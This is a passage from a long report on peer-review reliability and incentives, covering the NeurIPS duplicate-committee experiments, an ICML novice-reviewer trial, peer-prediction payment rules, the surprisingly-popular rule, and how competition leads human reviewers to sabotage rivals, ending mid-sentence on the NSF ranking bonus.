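Machine-learning conferences have tested their experts more rigorously. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. They split the reviewers at random into two committees, which separately reviewed and decided on the same randomly chosen 10% or so of submissions. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling reviewers which papers were in it. Authors knew because they had to answer two sets of reviews. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did, unless the other had found a fatal flaw.

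*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those of the second.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Committees reached different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
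| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees disagreed on only about a quarter of papers, but this is mostly because both rejected most of what they saw. Each committee would have accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. Disagreement fell slightly between the two years only because Beygelzimer and colleagues counted as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

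Correlations of 0.55 to 0.59 mean that two committees' average scores put about 69% to 70% of pairs of papers in the same order. Most papers had about three reviewers per committee, so by the Spearman–Brown formula two individual reviewers' scores would correlate at about 0.3, and they would order about 60% of pairs the same way. That is slightly more agreement than among ALMA's astronomers, perhaps because NeurIPS reviewers were judging finished papers rather than proposals.

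The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special presentation, and the other picked 25. Both committees picked three of the same papers, compared with about one expected by chance.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements came from errors rather than differences in taste, because one committee had missed something important that the other had found, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

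Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for strictness, about half of the variation in an individual reviewer's scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. They simulated committees of three such reviewers and found that about 62% of the papers one committee accepted would also be accepted by the other. They thought the lower figure they had observed, about 50%, could be due to the small sample. The second experiment had five times as many papers and got the same result, so the simulation probably overestimates agreement. This may be because reviewers of the same paper influenced each other during discussion, which made their scores more consistent than independent scores would have been.

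NeurIPS hasn't repeated the experiment since, although submissions grew from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). Growth alone may not have made reviewing less consistent, since consistency barely changed between 2014 and 2021, when submissions increased more than fivefold. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used review data from ICLR to simulate pairs of committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagreed about as much as the NeurIPS committees had in 2021.

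### What citations showed about the scores

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited papers submitted to the 2014 conference. They used the logarithm of the number of citations so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores were essentially unrelated to citations (a correlation of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). For the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they tracked down, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

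Selection explains some of this difference, since accepted papers all have high scores and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. If scores and citations correlated at 0.3 across all submissions and the conference simply took the top quarter, the correlation would be about 0.22 among the rejected papers, as Cortes and Lawrence found, but about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors lower than that, so reviewers probably were worse at telling good papers apart than weak ones, though the evidence isn't overwhelming. Even a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions would be weak, and citations may partly reflect the attention that papers receive for being at NeurIPS.

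Reviewers also had to say whether each paper might have a major impact. For accepted papers, their answers correlated with citations at 0.16. The best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

A rejected paper could still be promising. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

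Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as the goal. They argue that if mistakes are unavoidable, it may be better for different committees to make different mistakes, because a shared prejudice would shut out the same kind of paper every time. This supports giving rejected projects a second chance with new reviewers and including several kinds of reviewer in the pool, possibly some newcomers.

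### Recruiting and training novices for ICML

ALMA and ESO accepted whoever the applicants put forward. For the 2020 ICML conference, organisers instead tested novices before letting them review. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, wrote to mailing lists at five leading American universities, aiming at master's students and junior PhD students. They selected reviewers as follows:

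1. They collected 19 papers that had no public reviews, from colleagues who weren't taking part.
2. Of 200 students who signed up, 187 said which papers they would like to review. Each was assigned one, almost always one they had asked for.
3. The students reviewed it as if for the real conference, following written guidelines, and 134 finished.
4. The organisers deleted the students' numerical scores and judged only the written reviews. For 14 of the papers, the papers' own authors rated the reviews too. The research team or an outside expert also read them.
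5. They invited the 52 students whose reviews everyone had praised, and all 52 accepted.

Only 12% of those invited met the conference's usual requirements for people who volunteer as reviewers, which included two papers at leading conferences. They each reviewed three real submissions, as an extra reviewer alongside the usual three, and had a senior researcher to turn to for advice. The organisers also read the first drafts and asked for corrections, since many students had written about the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 took about half the time that a single meta-reviewer spends on the job. (Meta-reviewers are senior people who each oversee about 20 submissions.)

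Meta-reviewers then rated the reviews on a scale from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations), without knowing who was in the experiment.

| | Novices | Regular reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from meta-reviewers | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Length of review (characters) | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Had sent in at least one review by the first extended deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Self-rated expertise (out of 4) | 2.83 | 2.98 |
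| Self-rated confidence (out of 4) | 3.05 | 3.03 |

The novices also did better than the conference's hand-picked reviewers, who averaged 2.11, and better than regular reviewers from the same five universities. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the novices had only three papers each, while regular reviewers averaged 5.4, and the novices' papers matched their interests better. Stelmakh and colleagues consider the lighter load part of the treatment they were testing, but they accept that the better matching could explain some of the gap. Enthusiasm might explain some too. An analysis of NeurIPS 2020 found that first-time reviewers wrote better reviews than experienced ones, so the novices' advantage may fade.

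The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may also have rewarded length, which is easy to produce. More importantly, the ratings measured whether a review was useful and thorough, and nobody tested whether the novices' verdicts were right. The novices rated their own expertise lower than the regular reviewers rated theirs, but were just as confident.

Stelmakh and colleagues propose that junior reviewers could check technical details such as proofs, while senior researchers judge a paper's importance. In alignment work, novices would then check soundness and leave importance to experts. A fellowship could also easily copy the selection method, which needs only some unpublished papers whose authors would like feedback. Running it took the conference's workflow chair two to four days.

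### Why "as good as experts" can be a low standard

Students who review ALMA proposals agree with professors about as often as professors agree with each other, so in that sense they can fairly be called as good as experts. But two professors put a pair of proposals in the same order only 56% to 57% of the time, so matching them is not difficult.

Very poor judges could pass this test. Suppose again that two experts' scores correlate at 0.2, and that half of this agreement comes from a shared sense of quality and half from a shared liking for polish. A computer program that measured polish perfectly and nothing else would correlate with either expert's scores at √0.1, or about 0.32. It would put 60% of pairs in the same order as that expert, while the other expert would do so for only 56%. By this test, the program is better than an expert, although it can't detect quality at all.

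Asking more experts wouldn't expose the program, because they all favour polish. The program would correlate at about 0.60 with the average of ten experts, while an eleventh expert would correlate at only 0.38. To find out which judge recognises good research, organisers need evidence that doesn't come from the experts' impressions, such as flaws deliberately planted in a project or an attempt to replicate its results.

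## Peer prediction: paying reviewers when nobody knows the right answer

Coursera's staff could tell which students graded carefully because they had secretly graded one of the five submissions each student was given to grade. Nobody can check reviewers this way when a proposal's worth will stay unknown for years. If organisers pay a flat fee, a reviewer who skims earns as much as one who reads closely. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that economists and computer scientists devised for this situation. The organisers compare each reviewer's reports with those of other reviewers, using a formula under which, in theory, people earn most by reading carefully and reporting what they think. The reward can be money, course credit or anything else reviewers want.

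### Rewarding matches on one item

The simplest scheme, paying two reviewers whenever their verdicts match, discourages reviewers from reporting unusual opinions. Suppose only 10% of a batch of proposals are good, and each reviewer judges "good" or "bad" correctly 70% of the time. A reviewer who thinks a proposal is good should expect a second reviewer to agree only 38% of the time, because good proposals are so rare that the first reviewer is probably mistaken. That reviewer can therefore expect to earn more by reporting "bad".

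Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a solution in 2005. Organisers who know how common good items are and how accurate reviewers are can use each reviewer's verdict to calculate how likely the next reviewer is to give each possible verdict. They then pay each reviewer according to how accurate that forecast was. They set the payments with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters the highest average reward when they report their real probabilities.

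Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, turned a rule of this kind into a game about Halloween sweets. A house is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each player secretly draws one sweet from the same house, then claims to have drawn one kind or the other. Players who drew M&M's should think it 59% likely that another player did too, while those who drew gummy bears should think it only 34% likely. In one version, the payments were:

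| | Another player claims M&M's | Another player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| You claim M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| You claim gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If everyone else is honest, a player who drew M&M's earns $0.92 on average by saying so and $0.67 by lying. For a player who drew gummy bears, the averages are $0.90 and $0.57. Nobody gains by being the only liar, so honesty is what game theorists call an *equilibrium*. Unfortunately, there are other equilibria. If all the players claim M&M's whatever they drew, the organisers learn nothing about the house, yet each player earns $1.50, compared with an average of $0.91 when everyone is honest. Anyone who claims gummy bears instead gets only $0.30.

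Rules like this also require organisers to know in advance how reviewers' opinions are related, which they rarely do. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways around this. One is to ask the participants themselves, as Dražen Prelec did in 2004 with his *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person gives an answer and forecasts how everyone else will answer. People earn points for accurate forecasts and for giving an answer that is more common than the group forecast. This encourages honesty because people usually expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be, so it is their best guess at an answer that the group has underestimated.

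Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that Prelec's guarantee holds only as the number of people answering each question grows without limit, whereas a proposal might have three or four reviewers. Other researchers adapted the truth serum for small groups, but in their version, reviewers can earn the maximum reward by all giving the same answer, regardless of what they think.

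### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

The other way around the problem is to have each reviewer judge several projects. Dasgupta and Ghosh worked out how to do this for good/bad verdicts, and Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe a slightly simpler version. With two reviewers, Ana and Ben, it works like this:

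1. Ana and Ben each judge several projects, at least one of which they have in common. They don't know which ones they share.
2. For a project that both of them judged, each gets 1 point if their verdicts match and 0 if they don't.
3. The organisers randomly choose another project that Ana judged and a different one that Ben judged. If those two verdicts match, Ana and Ben each lose 1 point.
4. The organisers repeat this for every shared project, add up the points and convert them into the reward.

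Step 3 compares verdicts on different projects, so matches there can't reflect shared insight. They show how often Ana and Ben would match anyway, and the organisers reward only matches above that rate.

Suppose half the projects are good and each reviewer is right 70% of the time. When Ana and Ben judge the same project, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so they match 58% of the time. On different projects they match 50% of the time.

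| What the two reviewers do | Match on the same project | Match on different projects | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Both always answer "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ana reads carefully, Ben tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

More generally, if Ana is right with probability p, Ben with probability q, and a fraction g of the projects are good, the average reward per shared project is

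2(2p − 1)(2q − 1) × g(1 − g)

This gives 0.08 for the example above. If Ana improves from 70% to 80%, both reviewers earn 0.12. A reviewer who guesses (p = 0.5) earns nothing, however accurate the other is. The last factor is largest when half the projects are good. If only 10% are good, the 0.08 falls to 0.03, so the incentive to read carefully is weaker when good work is rare.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort with honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays reviewers more. This improves on the candy game, where honesty earned less than claiming M&M's every time. But the proof assumes that reviewers care only about the reward and their own effort, not about which projects succeed. That assumption fails for fellows competing for the same places. The proof also assumes that projects look alike to reviewers until they read them, and that reviewers don't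 collude.

### Scales with more than two grades

Real reviewers usually have more than two grades to choose from, and this creates a new way to cheat. Suppose two honest reviewers grade projects as weak, fair or strong, with the frequencies below. The numbers in brackets are how often each pair of grades would occur if the two reviewers' grades were unrelated.

| | Ben: weak | Ben: fair | Ben: strong |
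|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: weak | 15% (9%) | 14% (12%) | 1% (9%) |
| Ana: fair | 14% (12%) | 19% (16%) | 7% (12%) |
| Ana: strong | 1% (9%) | 7% (12%) | 22% (9%) |

Ana's and Ben's grades match 56% of the time on the same project and 34% of the time on different projects, so they earn the difference, 0.22. If they both write "weak" instead of "fair", these figures rise to 84% and 58%, and they earn 0.26, but the organisers can no longer distinguish fair projects from weak ones.

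Shnayder and colleagues checked how often real graders could gain in this way, using 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. Honest reporting earns the most under the simple rule if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely from the next grader. This was true of about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with more. Neighbouring grades tend to go together, so if one grader gives an essay 2 out of 5, the next is more likely to give it 3.

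Their solution, *Correlated Agreement*, counts two grades as a match if they occur together on the same project more often than they would by chance. In the table, weak and fair each match themselves and each other, and strong matches only itself. Honest reviewers and those who merge weak and fair now both earn 0.26. Shnayder and colleagues prove that under this rule, no strategy earns more than honesty, and that answering without looking at the work always earns less.

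To apply the rule, organisers must know which combinations of grades occur together more often than chance. They can estimate this from the reports, but Shnayder and colleagues' bound on the number of projects needed grows with the cube of the number of grades. By that bound, a five-point scale would need about 16 times as many projects as good/bad verdicts. For a fellowship with a few dozen projects, good/bad verdicts are more realistic, though they convey less information.

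Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, adjust the size of the payment as well. In one version, the organisers divide how often a pair of grades occurs on the same project by how often it occurs on different projects, and pay

1 + log(ratio for the shared project) − (ratio for the two different projects)

Two strong ratings have a ratio of 22/9, or about 2.4, while a weak and a strong rating have a ratio of 1/9, whose logarithm is −2.2. Reviewers therefore lose a lot if one rates a project strong and the other rates it weak.

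### When polish pays better than quality

All these proofs assume that reviewers can learn only their honest impression of a project's quality. In practice they can also see at a glance whether the prose is polished. Suppose half the write-ups are polished, polish is unrelated to quality, and each reviewer judges polish correctly 95% of the time. Ana and Ben decide to answer "good" for polished projects and "bad" for the rest. They match on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of shared projects and 50% of different ones. They earn 0.405, about five times as much as careful readers, and save the hours careful reading takes.

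Reviewers could all end up reporting polish without conspiring. Reading carefully and reporting polish each earn nothing when everyone else does the other. If a fraction x of the other reviewers report polish and the rest read carefully, a careful reader earns 0.08(1 − x) on average and someone who reports polish earns 0.405x. Once about one in six of the others report polish, a reviewer earns more by reporting polish too, even before counting the time saved.

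ALMA's astronomers did no better by this measure than the careful reviewers assumed here, who are right 70% of the time. If two of the astronomers each gave "good" to the half of the proposals they rated higher, they would agree about 56% of the time and earn 0.06.

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider payment rules that use only the reviewers' reports, require no prior knowledge of how reviewers' opinions are distributed, and work for groups of three or more. They prove that for every such rule, there are situations in which all the reviewers would be better off reporting a signal that takes little effort to observe than reporting quality.

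The proof supposes that polish has exactly the same statistical pattern as quality, so that reviewers see it equally often and agree on it equally well. Reports about polish then look just like honest reports, so they must earn the same reward. But reporting polish takes no effort, so every reviewer prefers it. If reviewers agree about polish more than they do about quality, the incentive to report polish is usually even stronger.

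Despite the theorem, low-effort signals don't always earn reviewers more. Shnayder and colleagues point out that reviewers have no reason to switch if the intended judgement earns more than any alternative could. For that to hold in the example with Ana and Ben, careful readers would have to judge quality correctly more than 95% of the time. Reviewers might be that accurate when checking whether a report describes a control condition, but not when forecasting whether a research agenda will matter. It would be even harder for careful readers to earn more if reviewers could all submit the same AI model's verdict, because those reviewers would agree almost perfectly.

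### Having experts check a few reports

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend using experts as well, but sparingly. The organisers choose some reports at random, ask an expert to judge the same projects, and reward those reviewers for agreeing with the expert. The organisers pay a fixed amount for all other reports.

The researchers prove that adding peer prediction to the unchecked reports increases the number of checks needed under every rule they considered, including the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule and its extensions. Peer-prediction payments reward reviewers for going along with the group, even if the group is reporting how polished the work is. The checks then have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of careful reading.

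Suppose, for example, that experts are right 90% of the time, that organisers compare reviewers with them using the Dasgupta–Ghosh formula, and that careful reading takes effort worth 0.02 on the formula's scale. When an expert checks a report, a careful reviewer earns 0.16 on average, and a reviewer who reports polish earns nothing. If unchecked reports earn fixed pay, checking one report in eight is just enough to make careful reading worthwhile, because 0.16/8 = 0.02. If unchecked reports earn peer-prediction rewards instead, experts must check 71% of reports before reviewers as a group do better by reading carefully than by reporting polish.

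With fixed pay, honesty is also a reviewer's best choice whatever the others do, so reviewers don't have to guess whether their colleagues are reading carefully.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had earlier dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed, without giving the calculation. They could be right in some cases. If careful reading took effort worth 0.08, for example, experts would have to check half the reports. Organisers can check less often if they raise the stakes. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that organisers can do this for free because the rewards are grades or points, but a programme that pays in cash can't. Still, they report that a peer-grading system built on the fixed-pay method worked well over three years in a large class.

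Spot checks only work if careful reading predicts the expert's verdict better than skimming does. If the experts also favour polished work, the checks will reward reviewers for noticing polish. Organisers could avoid this by planting flaws in some projects and checking whether reviewers find them. For example, a fellow who approves the lie detector that had only learned to spot the word "secretly" has made a mistake, however well the project is written.

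Luca de Alfaro and colleagues have proposed a hierarchy that would let experts cover more reviewers in the same amount of time. Experts check the reviewers at the top, and the organisers reward each lower layer for agreeing with the layer above. If the top reviewers have enough reason to be honest, so does everyone below them. A fellowship could put recent graduates at the top and new fellows beneath them. But reviewers in the lower layers could still do well by guessing what the layer above would like, if something easy to notice about the work predicted that well enough.

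### What people did when researchers tried it

The candy game was the first controlled experiment on whether people behave as the theory predicts. Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited 1,988 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play 861 games. In four of the five versions, groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds and could not talk to each other, but could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. The researchers used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from their claims.

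| Version | Games that settled on an uninformative pattern | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Always claiming M&M's pays best | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Always claiming either sweet pays equally well | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| No gain from unanimous claims | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| Unanimous claims pay very little | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

The last two versions used more complicated payments, designed to stop players from all making the same claim. The payments did stop this, but they didn't make the players honest. Many seemed to claim one sweet or the other almost at random.

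In the fifth version, people played alone and earned $0.90 a round whatever they claimed. Two thirds were honest throughout. The researchers suspect that the payment rules in the other versions prompted players to look for strategies that wouldn't otherwise have occurred to them.

This is strong evidence that people can find an uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other, but it has limits as evidence about reviewing. The researchers tested a rule for single items, not the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, under which always giving the same answer earns nothing. Players also knew which sweet they had drawn, so honesty took no effort. Reviewers paid a flat fee might report their impressions honestly but still not read past the abstract. Finally, the players had many rounds to learn, whereas a fellow might review three projects once. Near-peers who reviewed for several cohorts would have more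 chance to learn which answers pay best.

Some results are more encouraging. In a 2012 survey by Leslie John and colleagues, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the researchers used Prelec's truth serum to encourage honesty. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) found that, on a public polling platform, peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, in which people bet on events. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule called the *peer truth serum* on online workers. Shnayder and colleagues cite this as a study in which workers did not drift towards uninformative answers, but note that there were many possible answers, which makes it harder for workers to settle on one.

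The peer truth serum divides the reward for a match by the frequency of the matched answer, so matches on rarer answers pay more. In the earlier batch, where 10% of proposals are good and reviewers are right 70% of the time, about 34% of honest verdicts are "good". A reviewer who thinks a proposal is good has a 38% chance of matching another reviewer by reporting "good", which earns 0.38/0.34 = 1.12 on average. Reporting "bad" earns 0.62/0.66 = 0.94 on average, so the reviewer no longer gains by hiding an unusual opinion.

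Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, tried a version of this rule with students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. The students graded each other's quizzes for extra credit, and those rewarded through the peer truth serum graded more accurately than those rewarded under simpler rules. This is the test closest to peer review, and it shows that such rewards can work in a real class, although a quiz is much easier to grade than a research proposal. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that the experiment doesn't show whether students graded more accurately because they tried harder or because they were more honest.

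Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 methods of encouraging honest answers and found limited and generally weak evidence for their effects. One reason is that most of them are too complicated to explain to participants. A reviewer who doesn't understand how a reward works can't respond to it as the theory predicts, so Lehmann suggests that researchers focus on simple methods.

### Whether careful reviewers earn more

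Even if reviewers are honest, the rewards may not go to the right people. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (Shnayder and Parkes, 2016) applied several peer prediction rules to three million peer assessments from edX, an online course platform. Peers disagreed so often that graders would have earned relatively little extra for trying harder under any of the rules. The Correlated Agreement rule produced the least variable rewards.

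The example with Ana and Ben suggests how bad this could be for a fellowship. A careful reviewer averages 0.08 points per shared project, but each result is −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. After four projects, a careful reviewer has only about a 56% chance of being ahead of someone who tosses a coin. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 420 projects. The organisers could halve that number by averaging the subtracted term over many other projects instead of using one random pair, but it would still be far more than any fellow could review.

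Burrell and Schoenebeck use *measurement integrity* to mean the degree to which a reviewer's reward reflects the quality of their reports. They argue that theorists have neglected it by focusing on whether honesty is rewarded on average. A student with an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F might do well on average and still not get the grade they earned.

They first simulated courses in which 500 students each graded four submissions per assignment. The simulated students reported honestly but differed in effort and strictness, and the researchers compared the students' rewards with how far their grades were from the true scores. They then repeated the test on 10,857 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. Separately, they had one student at a time switch to a dishonest strategy and recorded how many places that student rose in the reward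 ranking.

| How the organisers set the reward | Does it reflect accuracy? | Does dishonesty pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average of the peers' grades | Best, along with a version that corrects for strictness | Yes, often |
| Exact match with another grader | Fairly well | Yes, often |
| Peer truth serum | Poorly | Rarely in the real data |
| Correlated Agreement | Poorly | Less than under the simple rules |
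| The Schoenebeck–Yu rule with a model of each grader | Next best after distance from the average | Rarely or never, in the best version |

The most effective way to cheat the simplest rule was to hedge. A student who thought a submission deserved 4 out of 10, in a class where the average was 7, would report 5 or 6. Hedging earns students more because it brings them closer to their classmates' average, but it makes their grades less informative about the work. The bonus that Merrifield and Saari proposed for astronomers who match the consensus has the same weakness.

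The model in the last row resembles the one that Piech and colleagues used on Coursera, but here its estimates of each grader are used to calculate how likely any two grades are to occur together. Burrell and Schoenebeck found that this gave the best balance between reflecting accuracy and resisting dishonesty. None of the several rules they devised themselves did much better on both counts.

The official grades in the Northwestern data came partly from an algorithm that used peer grades, which may have favoured rules that reward students for being close to their peers. A model of graders can only help if it fits them, and at Hamburg similar models did no better than a plain average. Burrell and Schoenebeck also didn't test features that graders can judge with little effort, so their best rule could still reward a class that graded on polish.

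In a fellowship where each person writes only a few reviews, no peer-prediction rule can reliably show who reviewed well, and the rules that come closest are easy to cheat. A few checks of whether reviewers catch planted flaws would measure something the organisers care about, at least for soundness, and reviewers would understand the checks.

### Finding a knowledgeable minority

Prelec's idea of asking people to forecast each other's answers can also be used to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Gao, Mao and colleagues mention that Prelec and Sebastian Seung used the truth serum in this way in 2006. Prelec and Seung later published the simplest version, the *surprisingly popular* rule, with John McCoy. The organisers ask everyone for an answer and for a forecast of how many people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that was more popular than people forecast,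 even if only a minority gave it.

Suppose ten reviewers read about the lie detector that had only learned to spot the word "secretly". Seven judge it sound and expect about 10% of reviewers to call it flawed. Three open the data and discover the problem. They realise that most people won't look, so they expect only 25% to call it flawed. The average forecast is 14.5%, but 30% call it flawed. Because "flawed" is more popular than the reviewers predicted, the organisers choose it, although a majority vote would have approved the project.

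The rule works because the three know something the others don't, and know that the others don't know it. It requires no payment, and no one has to identify the experts in advance. That makes it attractive for alignment research, where a single reviewer may have seen the flaw that invalidates a project.

But the rule needs more reviewers than most projects get. With three reviewers, a lone dissenter makes up 33% of the group, which will almost always exceed the group's forecast, so any dissenter can decide the result, whether that person is an expert or has misread the paper. If each reviewer wrongly calls a sound project flawed 10% of the time, about 27% of sound projects will get at least one mistaken dissenter. Ten reviewers hardly help if the organisers accept any excess over the forecast, because two mistaken dissenters are enough to exceed it, and about 26% of sound projects will get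 at least two. The organisers would do better to use the rule to choose which projects an expert should look at again, so that a false alarm would waste an hour of the expert's time instead of causing a good project to be rejected.

Forecasts are also harder to collect than verdicts. Shnayder and colleagues avoided rules that need forecasts, because forms for reporting beliefs are awkward to design and people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. Reviewers who want a particular result can manipulate the rule by forecasting that few people will share their opinion, which makes that opinion look surprisingly popular. The rule can only bring out knowledge that at least some reviewers have. If all ten like the polished report and none opens the data, they will all give a favourable verdict and forecast that the others will too.

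The rule is also less suited to judging whether a proposal matters. Someone who has found leaked test data can show it to the others and has good reason to think they missed it. But a follower of an unpopular school of thought may be just as sure that most people disagree, and the rule would treat the two the same way.

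## Reviewers who compete with the authors they judge

Fellows who apply for the same grants improve their own chances by giving a rival a bad review, and the proofs behind peer prediction leave out this motive. A fellow may read a project carefully, recognise that it is good, and still gain by calling it weak.

### What competition does to reviews

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) describes a laboratory version of academic publishing. Over several rounds, 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each picture to one of several exhibitions. In each round they also scored three anonymous pictures by other people from 0 to 10. Pictures with high scores were exhibited and earned their makers money. In one version every exhibited picture earned the same sum, while in the competitive version the successful artists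 split the reward.

*Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, reports that when artists shared the reward, many reviewers deliberately marked down pictures in the same exhibition as their own, and reviewers agreed less with one another. The researchers also hired 620 outside raters to judge the pictures independently. Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative but no more creative on average, and it led reviewers to reject more good work. Without competition, they accepted more weak work, which is the less serious mistake in triage.

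*Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) surveys similar studies. In one, employees gave lower grades to colleagues who were eligible for the same promotion, and inflated the grades of those who weren't. In another, entrepreneurs in India ranked each other by profitability. Their rankings became much less accurate when business grants depended on them, partly because people favoured friends and relatives. Paying for accuracy through a form of peer prediction reduced the favouritism.

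In a third experiment, students competed for a bonus by preparing letters for posting, then counted and rated each other's work. They under-counted their rivals' letters, but they relied more on lowering the quality ratings, which are harder to disprove. Rival fellows would probably do the same. A reviewer who falsely says that a report describes no control condition could be caught, but nobody can prove that a low rating for importance is insincere.

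Quotas can change whom people sabotage. In one experiment, women became more likely to under-report other women's output when at least one woman in each group was guaranteed the higher pay. By the same logic, a fellowship that reserves places for each research topic would make direct rivals of the people best qualified to review each other.

### Cheating in a ranking

If organisers average reviewers' scores, a selfish reviewer can give everyone the lowest score. Rankings are harder to exploit, because moving one rival down moves another up.

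In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) asked 55 students in a graduate AI course to cheat, to see how people do it. Each student played one of 20 authors, whose imaginary submissions had values from 1 to 20. Students knew the value of their own submission and of the four others they had to rank. A Borda count, the points system that Merrifield and Saari suggested for telescope proposals, combined the rankings. For four rounds the students played against honest bots and learned after each round whether their strategy had helped. In the fifth round they played against each other.

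The best simple strategy was to rank the closest rivals last. A student with a value of 10 who had to rank 16, 12, 7 and 2 would put 2 first, then 16, 7 and 12. Many students began by reversing the true order, which gains nothing on average because it helps strong students who do it and hurts weak ones.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who reversed the true order | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
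| Students who put their closest rivals last | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Cheating detected, with honest rankings for comparison | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Cheating detected, without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The top two rows leave out students whose strategy the researchers couldn't classify.

Fellows who review only once would probably cheat as clumsily as the students did in round 1. They also wouldn't know their own rank or their rivals' exact values. But clumsy cheating still damages the results, because a reversed ranking is wrong even if it doesn't help the reviewer who submitted it.

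The bottom two rows show how often a statistical test caught the cheating. It works like this:

1. For each author, calculate where their work finishes given the ranking they submitted, and where it would finish on average if they had ranked at random.
2. Add up the differences for all authors.
3. Pretend that the authors had written different submissions, shuffling the authorship 100 times, and recalculate the total each time.
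4. Suspect cheating if the real total favours the authors more than about 95% of the shuffled ones do.

By design, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. In the first four rounds, it worked well when the researchers supplied honest rankings, such as an instructor's, in place of the other reviewers' rankings. Without them it did little better than chance, because it judged each student's success against rankings that were also dishonest. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the poor result in round 5 to an unlucky assignment of reviewers, and the test with honest rankings did better in simulations with many assignments.

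The test shows that some people in a group are cheating, but not which ones. It also assumes that reviewers' honest errors are unrelated to their own work. That is doubtful in alignment research, where someone who builds lie detectors may sincerely think that other approaches are pointless. A programme whose experts have already ranked every project hardly needs the peers' rankings, but checking one cohort this way could still help organisers decide whether to trust later cohorts' rankings.

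### The National Science Foundation's bonus

In 2013 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried Merrifield and Saari's scheme on grant proposals for research on sensors. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* sets out the rules. Staff sorted proposals into groups of about 25 to 40, and each applicant had 30 days to review and rank seven other proposals from the same group. Applicants who didn't finish their reviews forfeited their own proposals, as at ALMA later. A programme director treated the merged ranking as advice and made the final decisions.

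Applicants could also move their own proposals up by as much as two positions if their rankings matched the group's. The bonus was approximately

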